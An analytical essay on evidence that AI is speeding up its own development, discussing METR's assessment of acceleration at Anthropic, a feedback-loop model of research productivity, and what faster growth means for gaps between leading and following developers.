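All of these figures are self-reported, and none measures how much faster the research is going. An increase in lines of code may only mean that the code is longer, and spending measures what goes into the research rather than what it produces. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. It also said that the report had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

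Staff can be right that AI makes them much faster even when the company as a whole speeds up far less. If AI makes 55% of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long as before. The remaining 45%, which might include waiting for experiments or deciding what to try, then takes up nine-tenths of the time.

Results from a public contest suggest more doubt about what AI can do alone. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each 1% gain had taken people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from an already highly tuned version, and they made only small contributions.

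Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. It quickly picks the low fruit, which stands for the easy discoveries, and leaves the rest to people. If this comparison is right, a burst of discoveries after each new model is little evidence of how long the discoveries will continue. But a better model may also make harder discoveries, and the speedrun test began after many of the easy improvements had already been found.

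### Two years of progress in one

The best evidence on feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results for models the company had not released, and interviewed its staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

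METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but calls that estimate very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Researchers told METR that AI helped them mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were still less important.

Anthropic had said in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to thezvi, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times that month and about 1.7 times later. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest internal models. The findings are closer than they sound, since all three estimates fall within METR's interval and a year is a short time to judge whether an acceleration is sustained. However, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August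 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR says its figure could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the review and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

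Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and its finding is much stronger evidence than the staff polls, but it rests on one company's data over one year.

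The finding answers one doubt from earlier in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to say, partly because Claude Mythos's striking results might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that could not continue. METR has since seen several more models and ruled out that explanation.

### From one index point to the next

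An acceleration shows that the feedback exists. To be self-sustaining, it has to continue even if nobody adds more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be, using the Epoch index. Their loop has three links:

1. A model that scores one point higher makes research more productive.
2. More productive research makes algorithms more efficient. From past growth rates, they estimate that 1% more research effort eventually brings about 1% more efficiency.
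3. More efficient algorithms raise the index. Each tripling of efficiency adds about seven points.

If one extra point raises research productivity by 15%, the added research produces one further point, and progress can sustain itself. If it raises productivity by less than that, each round produces a smaller gain than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real number by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI had no proven benefit for engineers at the start of that period, but Anthropic's staff later said it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, so each point leads to roughly 0.56 of another. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

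The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the result is sensitive to its inputs. It assumes algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cites a recent estimate of ten times. Staff probably overestimate their own productivity, so the true figure may be closer to two than four. The table shows how many further points one point would produce under each assumption.

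| | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes research 2 times as productive | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| AI makes research 4 times as productive | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Three of the four results are below 1, and the fourth depends on a productivity figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They add that even a correct figure for people's tasks would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because labour is only one input to research. I therefore think they are probably right about the period they studied.

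However, the average over 16 points may hide a much stronger effect at the end. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model in October said it made them about twice as productive as Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. If research as a whole gained as much, and the new model was less than about four and a half points ahead of Mythos 5, the loop would have passed the 15% threshold. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, so they are a reason to measure the latest gains properly but don't show that the loop has passed the threshold.

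The loop also needs only the abilities useful for AI research, which are mostly narrow and easy to check, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to software, mathematics and similar fields is more likely in the near term than one that covers everything. A system's gains in those fields could then compound until it far surpassed people, while it improved at an ordinary pace at running a company.

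### Leaders and followers

If AI development already had an $r$ above 1, a leader should be pulling away from the rest, but the public record doesn't clearly show this. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, the top score among released models rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026. This is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's trend of 14 a year since September 2024.

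Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that three of four measures of AI capabilities had accelerated. It fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That looks like a single improvement in method rather than a loop in which each generation of AI speeds up the next, although the first can lead to the second.

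Companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On Epoch's index, the best of these have stayed about three to four months behind the best closed models. A constant lag sounds as if the followers are keeping up, and under steady exponential growth they are. If capability grows at a rate $g$ and the follower is always a time $L$ behind, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{C(t)}{C(t-L)} = e^{gL}$$

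which doesn't change over time. At Genewein and colleagues' tenfold annual growth in effective computing power, a lag of three and a half months means that the leader has about twice as much.

When growth speeds up, the same lag in time means a larger ratio between leader and follower, so tracking only the lag would miss the widening gap. If effective computing power began to grow a hundredfold a year, a lag of three and a half months would mean a ratio of nearly four. With $r = 2$ and the leader's numbers from the first table, a follower with the same $k$ who is always half a year behind would be at a disadvantage of 1.2 to 1 after two years and 6 to 1 after 4.9 years.

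Ratios between models' capabilities depend on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as an exponential function of the index, so a steady gain of 14 points a year counts as exponential growth, and a fixed lead in points is a fixed ratio. If the index is used directly, the same progress is linear, and the ratio between two models a fixed number of points apart approaches 1 as both scores rise. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem, as does Cunningham and colleagues' question of whether one point leads to another. A value of $r$ is hard to interpret without knowing what $C$ measures.

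Followers can also copy the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff and training on its models' output. The two-learner model leaves out this advantage, which probably explains much of the steady lag. The advantage could weaken if leaders publish less, and McCandlish said one reason for Anthropic's redactions was to avoid helping others go faster.

The lag is also measured only between models that the public can use. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not yet released when METR reported on them. Open models may therefore trail the best system inside a company by more than three or four months, and outsiders would not see that gap grow.

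### A faster pace or a runaway

thezvi reads METR's report as a sign that AI could be designing its successors without people in less than a year, if one simply extends the trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more cautious forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May gave a 60% chance of a system that could do this by the end of 2028. Forecasters had expected less. In a survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029.

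People who expect a plateau can accept METR's finding too. Suppose people and chips push the index up by one point, and each point leads to half of another. The half point leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and the total approaches two. In general, if each point produces a share $s$ of another, feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

A loop with $s = 0.5$ therefore doubles the pace, which then stays at that level as long as the outside push grows as before. METR's estimate of 1.9 corresponds to an $s$ of 0.47, close to the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, and METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to values from 0.23 to 0.67. In the growth model, $r$ is below 1 whenever $s$ is below 1. If earlier discoveries by themselves make later ones neither harder nor easier, $r$ equals $s$, so Cunningham and colleagues' figure gives $r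 = 0.56$. At that value, a lab that learns twice as efficiently as its rival ends up with algorithms about five times as efficient.

However, a loop whose $r$ was on its way past 1 would also have produced a doubling at some point. The current evidence favours an $r$ below 1 but doesn't exclude one slightly above it. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill similarly find no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

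Another year or two of data would distinguish these possibilities better than any argument about bottlenecks. If staff and computing power grow at their old rates and progress stays at about twice its former pace, the loop's strength $s$ is probably near 0.5. If progress settles at five times its former pace, that would mean $s = 0.8$. If progress keeps accelerating while staff and computing power grow at their old rates, $s$ has passed 1, at least for now.

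The value of $r$ matters more for the gap between rival developers than for the gap between AI and people. Human brains hardly change from one generation to the next, so a machine that keeps improving will eventually pass any multiple of unaided human ability at the tasks in question, unless it reaches a ceiling. This is true for any value of $r$, but the value determines how long it takes. If $k$ is 0.2 a year, a hundredfold gain takes 90 years at $r = 0.5$, 23 years at $r = 1$ and just under five years at $r = 2$.
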